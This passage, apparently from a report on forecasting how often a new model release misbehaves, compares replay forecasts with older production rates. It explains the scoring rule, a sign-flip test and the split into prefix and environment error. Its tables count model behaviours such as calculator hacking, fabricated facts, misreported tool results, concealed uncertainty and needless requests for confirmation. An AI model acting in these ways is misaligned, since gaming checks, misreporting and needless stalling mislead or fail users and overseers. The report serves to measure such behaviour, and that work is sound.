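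Extremism accounts for three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts. No model failed those prompts, so the baseline predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, replay is right in 9 of 10 comparisons and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. A developer also cannot know in advance which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, replay was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. This advantage is smaller, though mistaking the direction of a small change usually matters less.

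Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of category and release. Most of this correlation probably reflects stable differences between categories, as some kinds of misbehaviour are 100 times as common as others. Based on the published rates, the correlation with GPT-5.4's actual rates is about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both.

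Replay was more useful where behaviour changed. It had lower loss than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the 9 categories that changed less, it was closer than the old rates in only 3, using the simpler measure of error as a factor. When little changes, the old rate is hard to improve on because it comes from production and contains no replay errors.

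### The scoring rule

The registered comparisons used the binomial negative log-likelihood. If a forecast gives a category the rate p, and K of N sampled responses fall into that category, the loss is

−[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N

The loss is lower when the forecast gives the observed counts a higher probability. This is a proper scoring rule, so forecasting the true rate gives the lowest expected loss. The researchers subtracted the baseline's loss from replay's loss for each category, then averaged over categories. The last column below shows that difference multiplied by 100,000, and positive numbers mean the replay forecast was worse. Rates are per 100,000 responses.

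| Category | Replay forecast | GPT-5.2 rate | Actual rate | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 339.0 | 244.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Misreported tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
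| Sum over all 20 categories | | | | +64.6 |

Common categories dominate the sum. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, which added about 105 to the loss in these units compared with a perfect forecast. The calculator hacking forecast was too low by a factor of 21 but added only 73, and the extremism forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5 and added 2.5. Without fabricated facts, the sum would favour replay. The copying error affected this category, and correcting it accounts for nearly all of the rise in the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. The overall verdict therefore depends on very few categories, although this does not justify dropping one after seeing its result.

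The rule also penalises overestimates more than underestimates by the same factor. For a rare behaviour, a forecast of twice the true rate adds about 1.6 times as much loss as a forecast of half the rate. A developer worried about missed harms would probably want the opposite. Williams and colleagues say they care most about forecasts that are wrong by a large factor in either direction, and they measure error that way for most of their descriptive results. They chose the likelihood for the formal tests because it matches how the counts arise.

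The p-values come from an exact sign-flip test. If replay and the baseline were equally good, each category's difference in loss would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test tries every combination of signs and counts how many give an average at least as favourable to replay as the observed one. With nine categories there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and 24 of them met this condition, so p = 24/512 = 0.047. The test treats categories as independent, but all 20 forecasts came from the same replay environment. One fault could therefore affect many of them at once, so the evidence may be weaker than the p-value indicates.

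### Environment error and prefix error

The split of forecast errors described earlier works by multiplication. Let A be the original forecast, made from GPT-5.2's conversations, B the rate when GPT-5.4 answered its own conversations in the replay environment, and C the actual production rate. Then

A/C = (A/B) · (B/C)

A/B is the prefix error (a prefix is the opening of a conversation), and B/C is the environment error. In an invented category with A = 20, B = 10 and C = 40, the old conversations double the forecast and the environment divides it by four. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast is half the actual rate.

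No prefix error exceeded a factor of about 2.5, so the environment error for calculator hacking must have been at least a factor of 8. Repairing the replay environment might have fixed the calculator hacking forecast, but collecting more recent conversations could not have.

The prefix error can come from changes in what users ask for, but also from GPT-5.2's earlier answers in the conversations, which can influence what GPT-5.4 does next. A developer could separate these two effects by comparing only the first messages of conversations, which follow no earlier answers. Because B requires production conversations with the new model, separating prefix error from environment error can explain a forecast's mistakes only after release. The environment error could help to correct the next forecast if the replay environment stays the same.

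### What a report should disclose

To judge a corrected result, a reader needs to know:

- the target population, period and definition of success, and the share of cases that each filter removed
- how the evaluator drew the deployment cases, how many had no score, and how many pairs and test-only cases remained
- the rule for copying cases, when the evaluator fixed it, and whether the test-only cases followed it too
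- the deployment-only estimate with its interval, next to the corrected one
- the raw test average, the rectifier, and the correlation between Y and F over the pairs
- the release and dates that the pairs came from, if the correction is for a different release or period
- how the evaluator computed the interval, and any coverage test, with the correlation in that test
- the result of any check on cases left out of the correction, and every change made after someone had seen the outcomes
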